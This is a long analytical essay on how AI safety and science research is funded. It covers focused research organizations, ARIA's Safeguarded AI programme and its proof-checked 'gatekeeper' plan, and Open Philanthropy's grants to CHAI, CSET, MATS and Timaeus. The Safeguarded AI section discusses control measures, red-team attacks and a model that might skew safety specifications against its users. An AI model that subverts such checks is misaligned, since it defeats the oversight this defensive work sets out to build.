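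An earlier study in *Nature Energy*, by Goldstein and three colleagues, compared 25 start-ups that ARPA-E funded in 2010 with rejected applicants and with similar clean-technology companies. The funded start-ups patented more than both groups. They did better as businesses than the rejected applicants, but no better than the similar companies. According to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*, an agency spokesperson objected that the study left out start-ups that grew out of university research the agency had funded. Goldstein still thought the agency was useful, telling UMass Amherst that an award lets a start-up take a break from fundraising and work on its technology.

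No government has randomly assigned research problems to either an agency like DARPA or an ordinary grant programme. Most of the case for the DARPA model therefore rests on the agency's famous successes, which, like histories of fields that grew, leave out the failures.

### Focused research organizations

Some gaps need a single dedicated team more than they need a manager with a plan. seL4 took about 22 person-years, counting the tools. A team of ten could do that in a little over two years, but no doctoral student could do it for a thesis, and much of the work would earn her few publications. A company would have trouble making money from software that anybody can download. Useful datasets and scientific instruments often have the same problem, since they take too much engineering for a university laboratory and bring in too little revenue for investors.

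In a 2022 article in *Nature*, Adam Marblestone and colleagues proposed the focused research organization (FRO), a non-profit built like a start-up, with full-time scientists and engineers who work towards one specified tool, dataset or technology. An FRO usually costs tens of millions of dollars and lasts about five years. The time limit is meant to stop it from taking on other work just to survive.

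Marblestone runs Convergent Research, a non-profit that launches focused research organisations. It looks for projects that are too large and too dependent on engineering for an academic laboratory, that produce something the public can use, and that a team could plausibly finish in the time available. Each project also needs someone to lead it full-time. Researchers mostly bring the ideas, and Convergent's staff help them write a technical plan, find donors and set up the organisation. In 2025 Convergent published the Gap Map, a list of research bottlenecks and of the tools that might remove them.

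The Lean FRO, one of Convergent's FROs, continues the line of work that HACMS drew on. Lean is a programming language in which people can write mathematical proofs that a computer checks. Leonardo de Moura started it at Microsoft in 2013, and by 2023 many mathematicians were using it. But they depended on a small group of developers to fix and improve it, and nobody had much reason to pay for dull but necessary work, such as making Lean faster and writing manuals. De Moura and Sebastian Ullrich set up the Lean FRO in 2023 to do that work, with philanthropic money and a five-year plan.

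Since then the team has released new versions regularly, improved the documentation and automated more of the routine steps in proofs. Lean has also become important to AI research. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which wrote its proofs in Lean, helped the company reach silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad.

The FRO deserves only part of the credit for this. Microsoft paid for Lean's first decade, and volunteers built mathlib, its main library of mathematics. Lean was already popular, so we can't tell how fast it would have spread with a few part-time developers. The Lean FRO is better evidence that a team of this kind can deliver the specific improvements it promised. It is still unclear who will maintain Lean after the FRO ends in 2028. Unlike a finished dataset, which can sit on a server for years, software soon stops working if nobody maintains it.

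Public funders have begun to adopt the idea. In December 2025 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds researchers at universities, announced a programme called Tech Labs. It planned to pay independent teams of full-time researchers $10 million to $50 million a year each, tied to milestones. These awards are much larger than a normal NSF grant, and the largest would exceed the budgets of most FROs. The milestones also give the government some of the power that a DARPA manager has, so a Tech Lab may be a cross between an FRO and a directed programme. ARIA, the British agency, works more like DARPA.

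### Which decisions the funder keeps

A directed programme and an FRO can cost about the same and last about as long. They differ mainly in who makes the decisions.

| Decision | Directed programme | Focused research organization |
|---|---|---|
| What problem to work on | The programme manager | Usually the founders, who then have to persuade a funder |
| Who does the work | The manager picks teams from several organisations | The founders hire one staff |
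| What method to use | The teams, within the manager's plan | The founders and their staff |
| When to change course | The manager, who can cut one team and extend another | The organisation's leaders, though the funder can withhold later payments |
| What happens at the end | The money moves to other programmes | The organisation closes, hands over its work or finds a new source of income |

A directed programme suits a problem when nobody knows which approach will work, or when the answer needs people from several organisations that don't normally work together. The manager can start several approaches and move money between them, which is hard to do within a single organisation whose staff joined to work on one approach. A focused research organisation (FRO) suits a problem that people broadly know how to solve, but where nobody is in a position to build the solution. If a tool needs 20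 people in one place for five years, splitting the money among four universities might produce only prototypes.

The two also need different expertise from the funder. The designer of a directed programme has to understand the field well enough to write a plan and notice when part of it is failing. A funder of FROs has to judge one plan and one group of founders, then mostly leave them alone. By the economists' reasoning, this is safe if the founders want the same tool as the funder, which is easier to check when they agree on a precise goal in advance. Funding an FRO is probably easier for a small foundation without someone like Kathleen Fisher on its staff.

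For AI incident reporting, the choice between a directed programme and a focused research organisation (FRO) depends on whether anyone knows what is stopping companies from reporting. If nobody does, a directed programme is better, because its manager can test several explanations at once. If the companies have already agreed to report and lack only a shared, secure system, an FRO could build it. The FRO would need to plan from the start for who will run the system after it closes, because incidents would continue.

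## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is a British government programme that applies DARPA's method to AI safety. It has a budget of £59 million, began in mid-2024 and is due to end in late 2027. Its first director designed it around his own idea of how to make AI safe, then dropped a large part of the plan in 2025.

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which the government set up in 2022, runs the programme. Amin and Wichers, in *Dominic Cummings’ "moonshot" agency awarded £52m to US tech firms*, trace ARIA to former prime minister Boris Johnson's adviser Dominic Cummings, who wanted a British DARPA without the usual red tape. They criticise the agency for giving public money to American companies. ARIA replies that over 80% of its funding goes to teams based in Britain.

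The first director was David Dalrymple, known as "davidad", a software engineer who helped invent the cryptocurrency Filecoin and worked at Twitter. According to ARIA's web page for the programme, *Safeguarded AI*, he had spent five years working out how mathematics could guarantee that AI is trustworthy. Yoshua Bengio joined him as scientific director.

### A proof before deployment

AI companies mostly decide whether a model is safe to release by testing it. Dalrymple argued in the programme's thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), that tests can reveal a danger but cannot rule one out. Suppose evaluators ask a model 10,000 questions and every answer is safe. They can be 95% confident that it gives unsafe answers to fewer than three questions in 10,000, but only if users ask the same kinds of question. Users may phrase things in ways no evaluator thought of, or connect the model to software nobody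 tested it with.

Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every situation within stated limits. He proposed a "gatekeeper", a process that lets an AI system operate only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that it is safe enough. There are four steps:

1. AI models and human experts write a mathematical model of the part of the world where the system will work, such as an electricity grid.
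2. The people whom the system could affect decide how much risk is acceptable, and the experts turn this into a precise rule.
3. AI models train a controller for the grid and search for a proof that it obeys the rule in every situation that the mathematical model allows.
4. A small, simple program checks the proof. Without a valid proof, nobody deploys the controller.

One of Dalrymple's example rules is that the controller must have less than a one in 10,000 chance of harming anyone who would have been safe if it had done nothing. Nobody has to trust the AI that does the hard work of finding the proof, because checking a proof is mechanical.

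If the experts' model of the grid allows for demand up to 20% above or below the forecast and for any two power lines failing at once, the proof covers every combination of these events, including untested ones, but gives no assurance if three lines fail. Dalrymple therefore also wanted software that compares incoming data with the model while the system is running, and a simpler backup controller that can take over when something unexpected happens.

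He hoped that a few successes would persuade rival companies and countries to use their most powerful AI only inside systems like this. In his simplified game-theory model of that choice, whether rivals kept to such an agreement depended on how long they had to wait and how much money they could make in the meantime. He aimed to make unrestricted use safe in less than 15 years, and for the restricted systems to earn more than 5% of what unrestricted AI would be worth.

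### The technical areas and the teams

Dalrymple divided the work into three technical areas, each of which had to answer a common objection to his idea.

| Technical area in 2024 | Objection it had to answer | Planned work | What ARIA did later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding | Nobody can state mathematically what "safe" means in the real world | A shared language and software for models, safety rules and proofs | Expanded it and renamed it "tooling" |
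| Machine learning | Systems that come with proofs will cost too much to compete | AI that writes models, finds proofs and trains controllers | Cancelled it in 2025 |
| Applications | Nobody will choose these systems over ordinary AI | A real deployment, for example in energy or medicine | Dropped the second phase and turned to cybersecurity |

ARIA first funded the theory behind the language. *Safeguarded AI*, Innovate UK Business Connect's notice for the first call, listed up to £3.5 million in funding for the first year and an expected 10 to 16 awards. ARIA now lists 22 theory projects. Most are at British universities, but researchers in Pisa and Tallinn lead others, and a few project leaders have no institution. Many of the projects are on program verification or category theory, a branch of mathematics about how structures fit together.

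Dalrymple gave these researchers a list of problems but expected them to change direction every few months. He planned to judge them largely by how much they built on one another's work. By Myers's reasoning, this was a cheap way to bring mathematicians into AI safety, since they could join without moving far from their existing work.

ARIA wanted a single new organisation to do all the machine learning work, and set aside £18 million for it, about 30% of the programme's budget. In April 2025 it opened a first phase, which paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. In June it opened the second phase to anyone, with a deadline of 1 October.

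The second call, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), asked for proposals of 30–50 pages, with up to ten on the technical plan and up to 40 on how the organisation would govern itself, recruit staff and protect its secrets. Applicants needed outside donors to promise at least £3.6 million if ARIA chose them, and would ideally include letters from people who had agreed to join. The organisation had to be a British non-profit, so companies and universities could apply only by setting up a separate body.

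These conditions reflected Dalrymple's view that AI that could reliably satisfy any rule would also be useful to people with bad aims, so whoever built it would need strong security and a board that put the public first. He had therefore given applicants the unusual task of designing a secure institution as well as a research plan.

### Cancelling the £18 million award

Around the deadline, Dalrymple told ARIA's chief technology officer and Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, that he would more likely than not select none of the teams. The chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised that this was possible so late. He quickly agreed, and so did the chief executive in a call soon afterwards. This account comes from *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview with Dalrymple that ARIA published on 28 November 2025 without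 giving the date of the decision.

His main reason was that general-purpose AI had improved faster than he had expected when he designed the programme. Each of the last four or five leading models had exceeded his forecast, and so had their scores from METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. He now expected AI companies to develop many of the abilities he had planned to pay for.

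This is a good reason for a funder to stop, because its money adds little if others will soon do the same work. Later evidence supports his view on finding proofs. In a 2025 test with 12,504 precise descriptions of what a program should do, ordinary AI models wrote programs with valid proofs for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. The Lean FRO used a general-purpose model to rewrite zlib, a widely used compression library, and prove that decompressing a compressed file always restores the original.

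But the plan involved more than finding proofs. AI companies have less reason to train power-grid controllers that are easy to verify, or to set up a non-profit whose board answers to the public, and better models do not lead to either by default. Dalrymple's argument supported making a smaller, different award at least as well as it supported making no award.

Ammann later gave a second reason, that countries had become less likely to agree on gatekeepers in time. ARIA then dropped the second phase of its applications work too, though teams in the first phase could finish. It had wanted to show developers a safer way to offer powerful AI than a chatbot open to everyone. That depended on developers keeping their riskiest models off the open market, and ARIA concluded that they would not.

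### The second thesis

Dalrymple became the programme's technical adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director. She had helped run the programme since before it began and had earlier founded Principles of Intelligence, which brings together AI researchers, neuroscientists and physicists. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the second version of the thesis, came out in May 2026.

She argues that AI can now write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme would build free tools that let large numbers of AI agents write proofs together. She moved the £18 million to this work. One of the tools is a database that accepts a claim only with a proof, so everything in it is true if the proof checker and its assumptions are sound. Other teams work on ways for people to inspect the agents' assumptions, and social scientists study who should decide which risks are acceptable.

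The programme's first use will be in cybersecurity. ARIA's chief executive, Kathleen Fisher, designed HACMS at DARPA. Dalrymple and Ammann both cite HACMS as evidence that proofs can keep hackers out. Dalrymple's leading idea was a verified firewall for power stations, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly send their data over the internet.

In May 2026 ARIA offered £20 million for this work, about a third of the programme's budget. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), asked for three to six "blue teams" to write secure software, with £2.5–3.5 million each, and one independent "red team" to attack it. The teams work in eight-week cycles. The blue teams build and verify a piece of software for six weeks, the red team attacks it for a week, and everyone spends the last week reviewing the results and choosing a new target. A blue team that started in September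 2026 could complete eight cycles before its funding ends in November 2027. ARIA expects each team to have two to four people and to spend up to £200,000 a cycle on computing, which comes to £1.6 million over eight cycles, about half of its grant.

These rules correct two weaknesses of the old plan. A team commits to a target for only eight weeks, so progress in AI can make that target obsolete without ruining the project. Applicants also write at most five pages, a tenth of the limit for the cancelled award.

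The programme's purpose has changed more than its method. In 2024 Dalrymple wanted to restrain powerful AI by deploying it only with a safety proof. The programme now mainly protects other people's software from attacks that use AI. This may well be more useful, but it no longer tests his original idea for controlling AI. ARIA has also moved the programme from "Mathematics for Safe AI", the research area Dalrymple set up, to one called "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

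### Can proofs make AI safe?

A proof is about a mathematical model, and the world may behave differently. Engineers understand a power grid well enough to model it, but nobody can write equations for how millions of people will react to a persuasive chatbot. Dalrymple answered this objection partly by limiting early applications to areas where scientists already agreed on the basics, could measure what mattered, and could make predictions that small errors would not invalidate. These conditions make the programme more likely to succeed, but they exclude many of the situations in which people most fear AI, and success with power grids would have told us little about those situations.

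This problem is smaller in cybersecurity because a program is already a precise object. As in HACMS, the proofs still assume that the hardware has no faults. ARIA hopes eventually to extend the proofs down to the processor, but it acknowledges that many processors have no complete mathematical description.

Even a perfect model does not help if people write the wrong rule. If a firewall provably blocks every message from an unapproved sender, an attacker who steals an approved engineer's password will still get through, and the proof will still be correct. Ammann conceded in *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter to possible applicants published in SoTA Letters, that "a proof is only as strong as the specification it checks against". Her main protection against this is the red team, which can attack things the blue team forgot to specify.

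The call also excludes some kinds of attack, including tricking employees, tampering with suppliers' software and exploiting badly configured systems. ARIA estimates that the attacks the call covers account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks. Perfect software would therefore prevent less than half of the damage, though it would let defenders concentrate on the rest.

The oldest objection was that proofs take too much work. CompCert, the verified compiler, took six person-years and about 100,000 lines of proof. Ammann replies that AI has made proofs much easier to produce, and the test results above support her. But in that test somebody had already written the precise description of each program. For real software, writing that description is often the hardest part, and it becomes a larger share of the work as proofs get easier.

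AI could help write the descriptions, but then people would need to trust it more. A checker can catch a false proof but can't detect when a rule leaves out something important, either by mistake or because a model is working against its users. Ammann lists this kind of dependence on AI among her open questions, and asks whether it is safe to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable until 2030.

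Free tools could also speed up AI development. Dalrymple expects AI companies to train new models on the toolkit, because a proof checker gives feedback that is much harder to cheat than ordinary software tests. He considers this good for everyone, since better models would make the tools more useful. A funder worried about how quickly AI is improving might disagree.

### Who paid for the change of plan

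Several people had supported the original idea, and Dalrymple published a general case for it in 2024 with co-authors including Bengio, Ammann and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. He also asked for comments on the first draft of his thesis, and moved the applications work earlier because people doubted that the method would suit real users. But he chose the approach, wrote the plan and made the forecast of AI progress that the plan depended on. The forecast turned out to be wrong, and the largest part of the programme failed as a result.

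A committee might not have funded such an unusual idea. It would probably also have been slower to drop it, given how often foundations fail to revise their plans. ARIA dropped it after only a few conversations, before it had signed a contract or anyone had left a job to join the new organisation. In this respect its approach resembles emergent strategy.

The change also cost some applicants money. ARIA supported up to five teams while they wrote their proposals, but any other team worked at its own expense. As a rough illustration, suppose eight teams each had three people working on a proposal for three and a half months. That is seven person-years, or £700,000 at £100,000 a year, about 4% of the £18 million. If the money does 5% more good in its new use, the change was worth it overall, though the benefits went to other people. Teams had also asked donors for conditional promises and friends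 for commitments to join, and may find it harder to ask again.

ARIA could have reduced these costs. METR published its measure of AI progress in March 2025, shortly before the first phase opened, although some of the models that changed Dalrymple's mind came out later. The call asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf AI could already do and to predict how far ordinary progress would take it. ARIA could have made those measurements itself before inviting proposals, and announced a level of performance at which it would cancel the award, so that applicants could judge the risk. ARIA could also have paid every serious team for its proposal.

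The same small group designed both plans. Ammann worked on the first, and Dalrymple still advises on the second. The new focus is also close to Fisher's expertise, so she can judge the work better but may be slower to doubt it. An outside reviewer with no stake in formal verification would help.

### Results so far, and what 2027 will show

No system has yet gone into use with the kind of guarantee that Dalrymple described in 2024. The theory teams are writing a dissertation-length common definition of the language for models, rules and proofs. The most developed public example of ARIA's applications work is a project on medicine supply chains. HASH, a start-up, interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, modelled mathematically how drugs move through it and identified where safeguarded AI would be most useful. It is now working with companies to build and test products.

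ARIA planned to start the first cybersecurity projects in September 2026 but has not yet named the teams. It still accepts proposals from blue teams, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* gives 31 October as the next cut-off date.

The cancellation also left the programme's software tools without a planned maintainer. Under the 2025 schedule, the software teams were to finish the tools in August or September 2027 and hand them to the new machine-learning organisation, which will now not exist. Ammann lists the upkeep of the tools as an unsolved problem, as it is for the Lean FRO.

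By the end of 2027, the red team's reports should show roughly how large a program a small team can verify in six weeks, and how often expert attackers still get in. Outsiders could compare these results with projects like the zlib proof, which was completed without ARIA's design. If other groups have verified equally ambitious software by then, the programme will have added little beyond its tools. Adoption will take longer to judge because operators of power grids and water systems are slow to replace equipment.

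Ammann defines success during the programme as a few credible demonstrations and a toolkit that makes them possible. She expects the most important uses to come later, from people whom ARIA may never fund. That is reasonable for basic tools, but it means a disappointing result in 2027 would not settle whether the plan was wrong. ARIA could make the plan easier to judge by setting targets now for, say, 2030, such as a certain number of operators running verified software and someone outside the programme paying to maintain the tools.

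## Launching an institution: CHAI and CSET

ARIA tried to create a new institution by holding a competition, then cancelled the award. A funder can also pay to set up an institution around one leader it already trusts. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, made two early grants of this kind, one for technical research at Berkeley and one for policy research in Washington.

### A research centre led by Stuart Russell

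In August 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended $5,555,550 over five years for the University of California, Berkeley, to launch the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of one of the most widely used AI textbooks, led the center. Three other Berkeley professors and four from Cornell and the University of Michigan joined him. Possible research topics included inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works out what people value by observing them.

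Open Philanthropy's staff had talked with Russell several times about supporting his work. After they decided to make AI risk a major priority for 2016, they began to discuss a new centre with him "in more concrete terms". Open Philanthropy had therefore chosen the subject before it settled on this project. It did not say who first suggested the centre, and the idea could have come from either side, since Russell was also applying to the US National Science Foundation for $7–10 million over ten years.

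Open Philanthropy chose Russell because it thought he cared more about the risks of advanced AI than any other mainstream academic of his seniority, communicated well, and had a good reputation throughout the field. It hoped that a centre at a major university would make AI safety a normal part of machine learning and help curious researchers learn about it. It also noted that successful funders of new fields had very often created academic centres, though looking only at successes doesn't show how often funders created centres and failed.

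Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and later about $7 million a year. The grant averaged only $1.1 million a year. He had about $2.1 million from three other sources, but $1.5 million of it was spread over ten years and he had already committed most of the total. Open Philanthropy knew of no other funder likely to give the centre much money soon.

When they made the grant, the staff recorded a 50% chance that, two years later, the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of their technical advisers would think it had a reasonably good reputation. If the two conditions were equally likely and independent, this implies about a 71% chance for each. The spending target was fairly demanding, because if CHAI spent the grant evenly, it would need almost $1 million a year from other funders. But a centre could meet both conditions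 without making AI any safer.

In 2021 Open Philanthropy renewed its support with $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the first grant's annual amount, to expand research and student training. In announcing the renewal, it did not report whether the forecast had come true or what the first grant had achieved. The renewal suggests the funder was satisfied, but the funder had also chosen Russell, so outsiders would need other evidence to judge the centre.

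### A think tank led by Jason Matheny

In January 2019, Open Philanthropy recommended a much larger grant than the Berkeley one. Georgetown University received $55 million over five years to launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that advises the US government on AI and national security. Luke Muehlhauser investigated the grant.

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the reasons for choosing Jason Matheny to lead the center. He had worked in global health for years, run IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, and served on a national commission on AI. Staff had checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. They also thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology and shared their interest in doing as much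 good as possible for the money.

Again, the funder did not say whose idea CSET was. Good Ventures later described CSET as "incubated by Open Philanthropy's January 2019 support", but a funder can incubate someone else's idea. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Jordan Schneider, who runs the newsletter and podcast, offered a theory that CSET exists only because Matheny persuaded funders that competition with China over AI mattered. Schneider had spent years failing to persuade people of the same thing.

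Open Philanthropy was already interested in part of the subject. It had paid for outreach about *Technology Roulette*, a report by former Secretary of the Navy Richard Danzig. The report warned that technological superiority does not make a country secure, because it does not prevent accidents. Helen Toner, a member of CSET's founding team, had also worked at Open Philanthropy, where she advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI policy. Given such close ties, the idea may have developed over many conversations, and the people involved might not agree on who had it first.

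The reasons for choosing Georgetown are less clear, since Open Philanthropy made a case only for Matheny and his team. A university in Washington is an obvious place for people who brief officials, and some of the founding team had taught at Georgetown. Matheny later added, in ChinaTalk's *Matheny on RAND's Legacy and Future*, that a small centre can use the infrastructure of an institution with thousands of people.

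Open Philanthropy published no numerical forecast for CSET but listed four reservations. Nobody understood advanced AI well, so it might be too early to give useful advice. CSET might draw attention to AI and bring on regulation too soon, which could do harm. If Matheny left, the funder would have to reconsider its support. Any new organisation would also meet unforeseen problems.

The worry about regulation is now the most outdated. By 2024 Muehlhauser thought AI companies needed substantial regulatory guardrails. If the funder had written its 2019 caution into a detailed plan of work, CSET might have spent five years following advice the funder no longer believed.

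Matheny did leave, and later ran RAND, a much larger research organisation. Dewey Murdick, from the founding team, succeeded him at CSET. Toner became interim director in 2025 and is now executive director, according to Georgetown University. Much of the case for CSET had rested on Matheny, but it survived his departure, probably in part because he had recruited colleagues who could lead it. Open Philanthropy added general support of $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years that August. Its grants to launch and sustain CSET came to nearly $102 million.

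The evidence of CSET's influence comes mostly from people close to it. Toner told ChinaTalk that one founding goal was to show other think tanks a different way to work, with a data science team and specialists who read Chinese sources. She said that RAND and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, now do similar things. RAND is weak evidence that others copied CSET, since Matheny could have brought the idea with him from CSET. Toner also gave more specific examples, saying that CSET had asked Biden administration officials whether they had the information they would need to enforce limits on American investment abroad, and that it had analysed about 3,000 of the Chinese military's AI contracts.

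Founders Pledge's *Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, a recommendation to donors, reports that several CSET staff have moved into government jobs, which was one of CSET's aims. It also cites the opinion of Open Philanthropy, CSET's founding funder, as a reason to support CSET, so a donor who follows the recommendation is relying partly on the judgement of the funder that launched it.

### Two projects that started small

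Muehlhauser and his colleagues often point to a different kind of success. Berger's letter traces MATS, the training programme for AI safety researchers, to a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to a students' side project. Hazell cites the same grant in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* (2026) as evidence that small, speculative grants can create important organisations.

The grant records don't fit this account neatly. The $250,000 went to Stanford University in December 2019 for student education about global catastrophic risks. Two teachers of the course "Preventing Human Extinction" planned to spend it on student research and a speaker series, according to Good Ventures' *Stanford University — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*. In January 2021 their group, by then called the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, received another $1.5 million over two years for student fellowships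 and other purposes (Good Ventures' *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*).

MATS came after that. In December 2021, ozhang, evhub and Victor W announced in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger* that the initiative had been running a trial for six weeks. Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, was the mentor. Ryan Kidd, one of the five pilot participants, told the podcast Into AI Safety that the organisers chose all five from an existing introductory course on AI safety. Open Philanthropy then gave three grants totalling $195,000 for the programme itself.

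The funder's role in MATS was therefore larger than a single cheque for $250,000, but less deliberate. It paid for a group of students and teachers interested in catastrophic risks, and some of them later created a programme that the original grant did not mention. The starting cost was at least $1.9 million including everything above, though much of that paid for other activities.

Timaeus, a research non-profit, began with even less money. It uses singular learning theory, a mathematical account of how models learn, to study why neural networks behave as they do. In August 2023 it received its first $143,000 through Manifund, a platform that gives individuals, called regrantors, a budget to award as they see fit. Four regrantors contributed. Manifund does not say whether the regrantors or the founders made first contact, though it describes regranting in general as proactive.

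In 2026 Timaeus joined researchers from the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute to form Resolution. The founders wanted one large organisation so that ideas from different research areas could mix every day instead of every six months. They also thought a larger organisation could better afford the security that AI companies might demand before sharing their most advanced models. In their launch announcement, they gave a first target of $100–150 million. This suggests the plan was mostly theirs, whoever first contacted Coefficient Giving.

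According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing the organisation needs. The two sides went from their first conversation to a confirmed grant in six weeks.

| Institution | Earliest grant | What the funder knew at that point | Later support |
|---|---|---|---|
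| CHAI | $5.6 million over five years | The leader, the senior researchers and the likely topics | $12 million over five years |
| CSET | $55 million over five years | The leader, the team and the goals | $46.9 million in two grants |
| MATS | $250,000, for student education | Two teachers and their course; no plan for MATS | $1.5 million for the Stanford group, then grants for MATS itself |
| Timaeus | $143,000 | Founders with a research idea | Part of Resolution, which received $160 million |

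### Why four successes cannot settle the question

All four institutions still looked worth funding years after they began, which is why people tell their stories. Manifund says that "looking at a few successes can prove the value of our program", because a few hits matter more than everything else. A few hits could justify a programme if they were valuable enough to make up for all the failures, so we need to know how valuable they were.

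Manifund measures this by treating Timaeus like a start-up. It calculates that its $143,000 share would have grown 53 times, to $7.6 million, by the time of the Resolution grant, which is more than the $5.2 million it had spent on all its regranting. Investors in a company can sell a stake that has grown in value, whereas the $160 million is money that Coefficient Giving has agreed to spend, and Resolution has barely begun to spend it. The calculation would give the same return if Resolution achieved nothing.

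The four cases are also closely connected. Kidd, who now speaks for MATS, counts Timaeus among the organisations that MATS alumni founded. Kidd and Hubinger, the first MATS mentor, were two of the four people who first funded Timaeus. Coefficient Giving is a major funder of MATS and the only initial funder of Resolution. The success of Timaeus is therefore partly a success of MATS, and one funder's opinion decided much of what we count as success.

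Even with independent cases, we would need to know how often each method fails. The CSET grant would have paid for about 385 grants the size of Timaeus's. If one in 100 of them led to something as valuable as CSET, the funder would have expected almost four successes. If only one in 1,000 did, there would have been a 68% chance of getting none. The small grants would also have required hundreds of investigations, and the successful ones would have needed much more money later.

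Failures are harder to find than successes. Hazell admits that many of the most impressive successes he knows of are too sensitive to describe, and grantmakers have even less reason to publicise their mistakes. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 may be one. OpenAI, then a non-profit, is now one of the companies Muehlhauser has accused of "creating enormous risks to humanity". But it existed before the grant, and we don't know whether it would have been less careful without the money. The advocacy group whose head published his rejection letters began on its founders' initiative and closed in 2025 because funders turned it down. Its closure is evidence of the funders' opinion, not of the quality of its work.

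A researcher could do a better test with public records, since Manifund publishes every regrant and Open Philanthropy kept a database of its grants. They could list every organisation that received its first large grant between 2016 and 2023, find out who proposed each grant, and check which organisations still exist, who else funds them and what outside experts think of their work. The list would omit proposals that funders rejected, but it would include funded organisations that failed.

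The cases suggest that some projects can start smaller than others. MATS tested its idea on five people over a few months. CSET needed former intelligence officials, data scientists and Chinese linguists before it could offer the government anything new. Toner recalls that when its founders talked about a whole organisation for technology and security, people asked, "Like, four people?" A funder that had waited for proposals in 2019 would probably have received some for one or two researchers. A large first grant is easier to justify when a small version of the project would not work than when the founders could run a cheap trial.

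### Depending on the founding funder

An institution that owes its existence to one donor may adopt that donor's views, avoid criticising the donor, or suffer when others attack the donor. In AI safety, these risks also apply to institutions that the largest funder didn't launch, because so many rely on its money.

Most of the public argument about this took place in one online discussion in 2024. Muehlhauser wrote in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (2024) that his organisation had funded hundreds of people who disagreed with it about fundamental questions, including whether AI could cause a global catastrophe. Its grantees often campaigned for different policies, sometimes nearly opposite ones.

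CSET supports his case. Six years after it opened, Toner said that most of her team were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AI would soon match people at most kinds of work. The founding funder takes that possibility very seriously, so CSET had evidently not hired only people who shared the funder's view. Toner, who comes from the AI safety community, did hope to do more work on the most advanced AI. She said this was because researchers can now study real systems instead of hypothetical ones, which is a good reason regardless of who funds the work.

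Funders can also influence a field when founders don't propose projects they expect to be rejected. Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, had told Open Philanthropy that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy work. Muehlhauser argued that this should hardly matter to founders, because other donors had millions of dollars available for such work, perhaps tens of millions, and years of searching had turned up only a few good opportunities.

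Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, a non-profit in the same community, disagreed. He thought Good Ventures' preferences discouraged people from starting conservative groups, and that Open Philanthropy rarely met the people who could run them. Both accounts could be true. If conservatives expect a rejection and don't apply, the funder will see few good proposals and conclude that few exist. A donor with conservative credentials could test this by opening its own call for proposals and comparing the applications with those Open Philanthropy received.

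Habryka also thought that Open Philanthropy was happy to work with its critics, but that publicly criticising Good Ventures or Dustin Moskovitz might make it harder to get a grant. On a 2025 podcast that Telleen-Lawton describes in *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, Habryka claimed that Moskovitz had become more concerned about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that this severely restricted what Open Philanthropy could do.

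Muehlhauser later posted examples that a colleague had collected of staff and grantees criticising leading AI companies (lukeprog). Habryka questioned some of them, and Muehlhauser agreed that two of the people worked for a publication his organisation had never funded. The remaining examples show that grantees can criticise AI companies, but Habryka's complaint was about criticism of the donor, and most of the evidence for that is his own impression. More evidence is hard to gather because people who keep quiet to protect a grant are unlikely to say so. An anonymous survey of current and former grantees would help, particularly if someone other than the funder ran it.

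Resolution will face this problem from the start. Its founders decided not to join an AI company partly because "We might need to yell" if alignment turned out to be too difficult. They also thought safety research inside the companies had narrowed to too few approaches. They plan to give research directors a lot of freedom to keep the new organisation from narrowing in the same way. But Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder for now, and about a third of the grant is conditional. The conditions concern hiring and computing rather than opinions, and the founders intend to raise money from other donors once they can show results.

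Opponents may also use a policy organisation's donor against it. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2025 that a policy group's sources of money affect its position and influence, which is much less true of a charity that delivers services. Muehlhauser had already conceded that some groups might prefer donors without Open Philanthropy's connections to AI companies. He also answered critics who portrayed Open Philanthropy as hostile to technology by pointing out that it had funded a great deal of scientific research. A grantee that gets most of its money from one donor may have to answer the same accusations, even if it disagrees with the donor. CSET is especially vulnerable because it needs officials of both parties to trust its advice.

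Open Philanthropy's main answer has been to find other donors. Many grantees limit the share of their income that comes from Good Ventures, so a dollar from another donor can let them accept roughly one more from Good Ventures. With a 40% limit, each outside dollar makes room for about 67 cents, so an institution that grows quickly must also find new donors quickly. Open Philanthropy has also sometimes offered formal matching for outside gifts.

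Open Philanthropy has slowly become less dependent on Good Ventures. Habryka guessed in 2024 that Good Ventures still supplied 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced. Muehlhauser denied this, especially for his own team, and Habryka accepted that the share might be much lower in AI policy. Berger's figures for 2025 suggest it was nearer 80%, with other donors giving over $200 million of a total of more than $1 billion. Some of those donors might have given the money without any advice, and others rely on Open Philanthropy's staff to choose their grants. An institution with several donors can still lose them all at once if they follow the same adviser.

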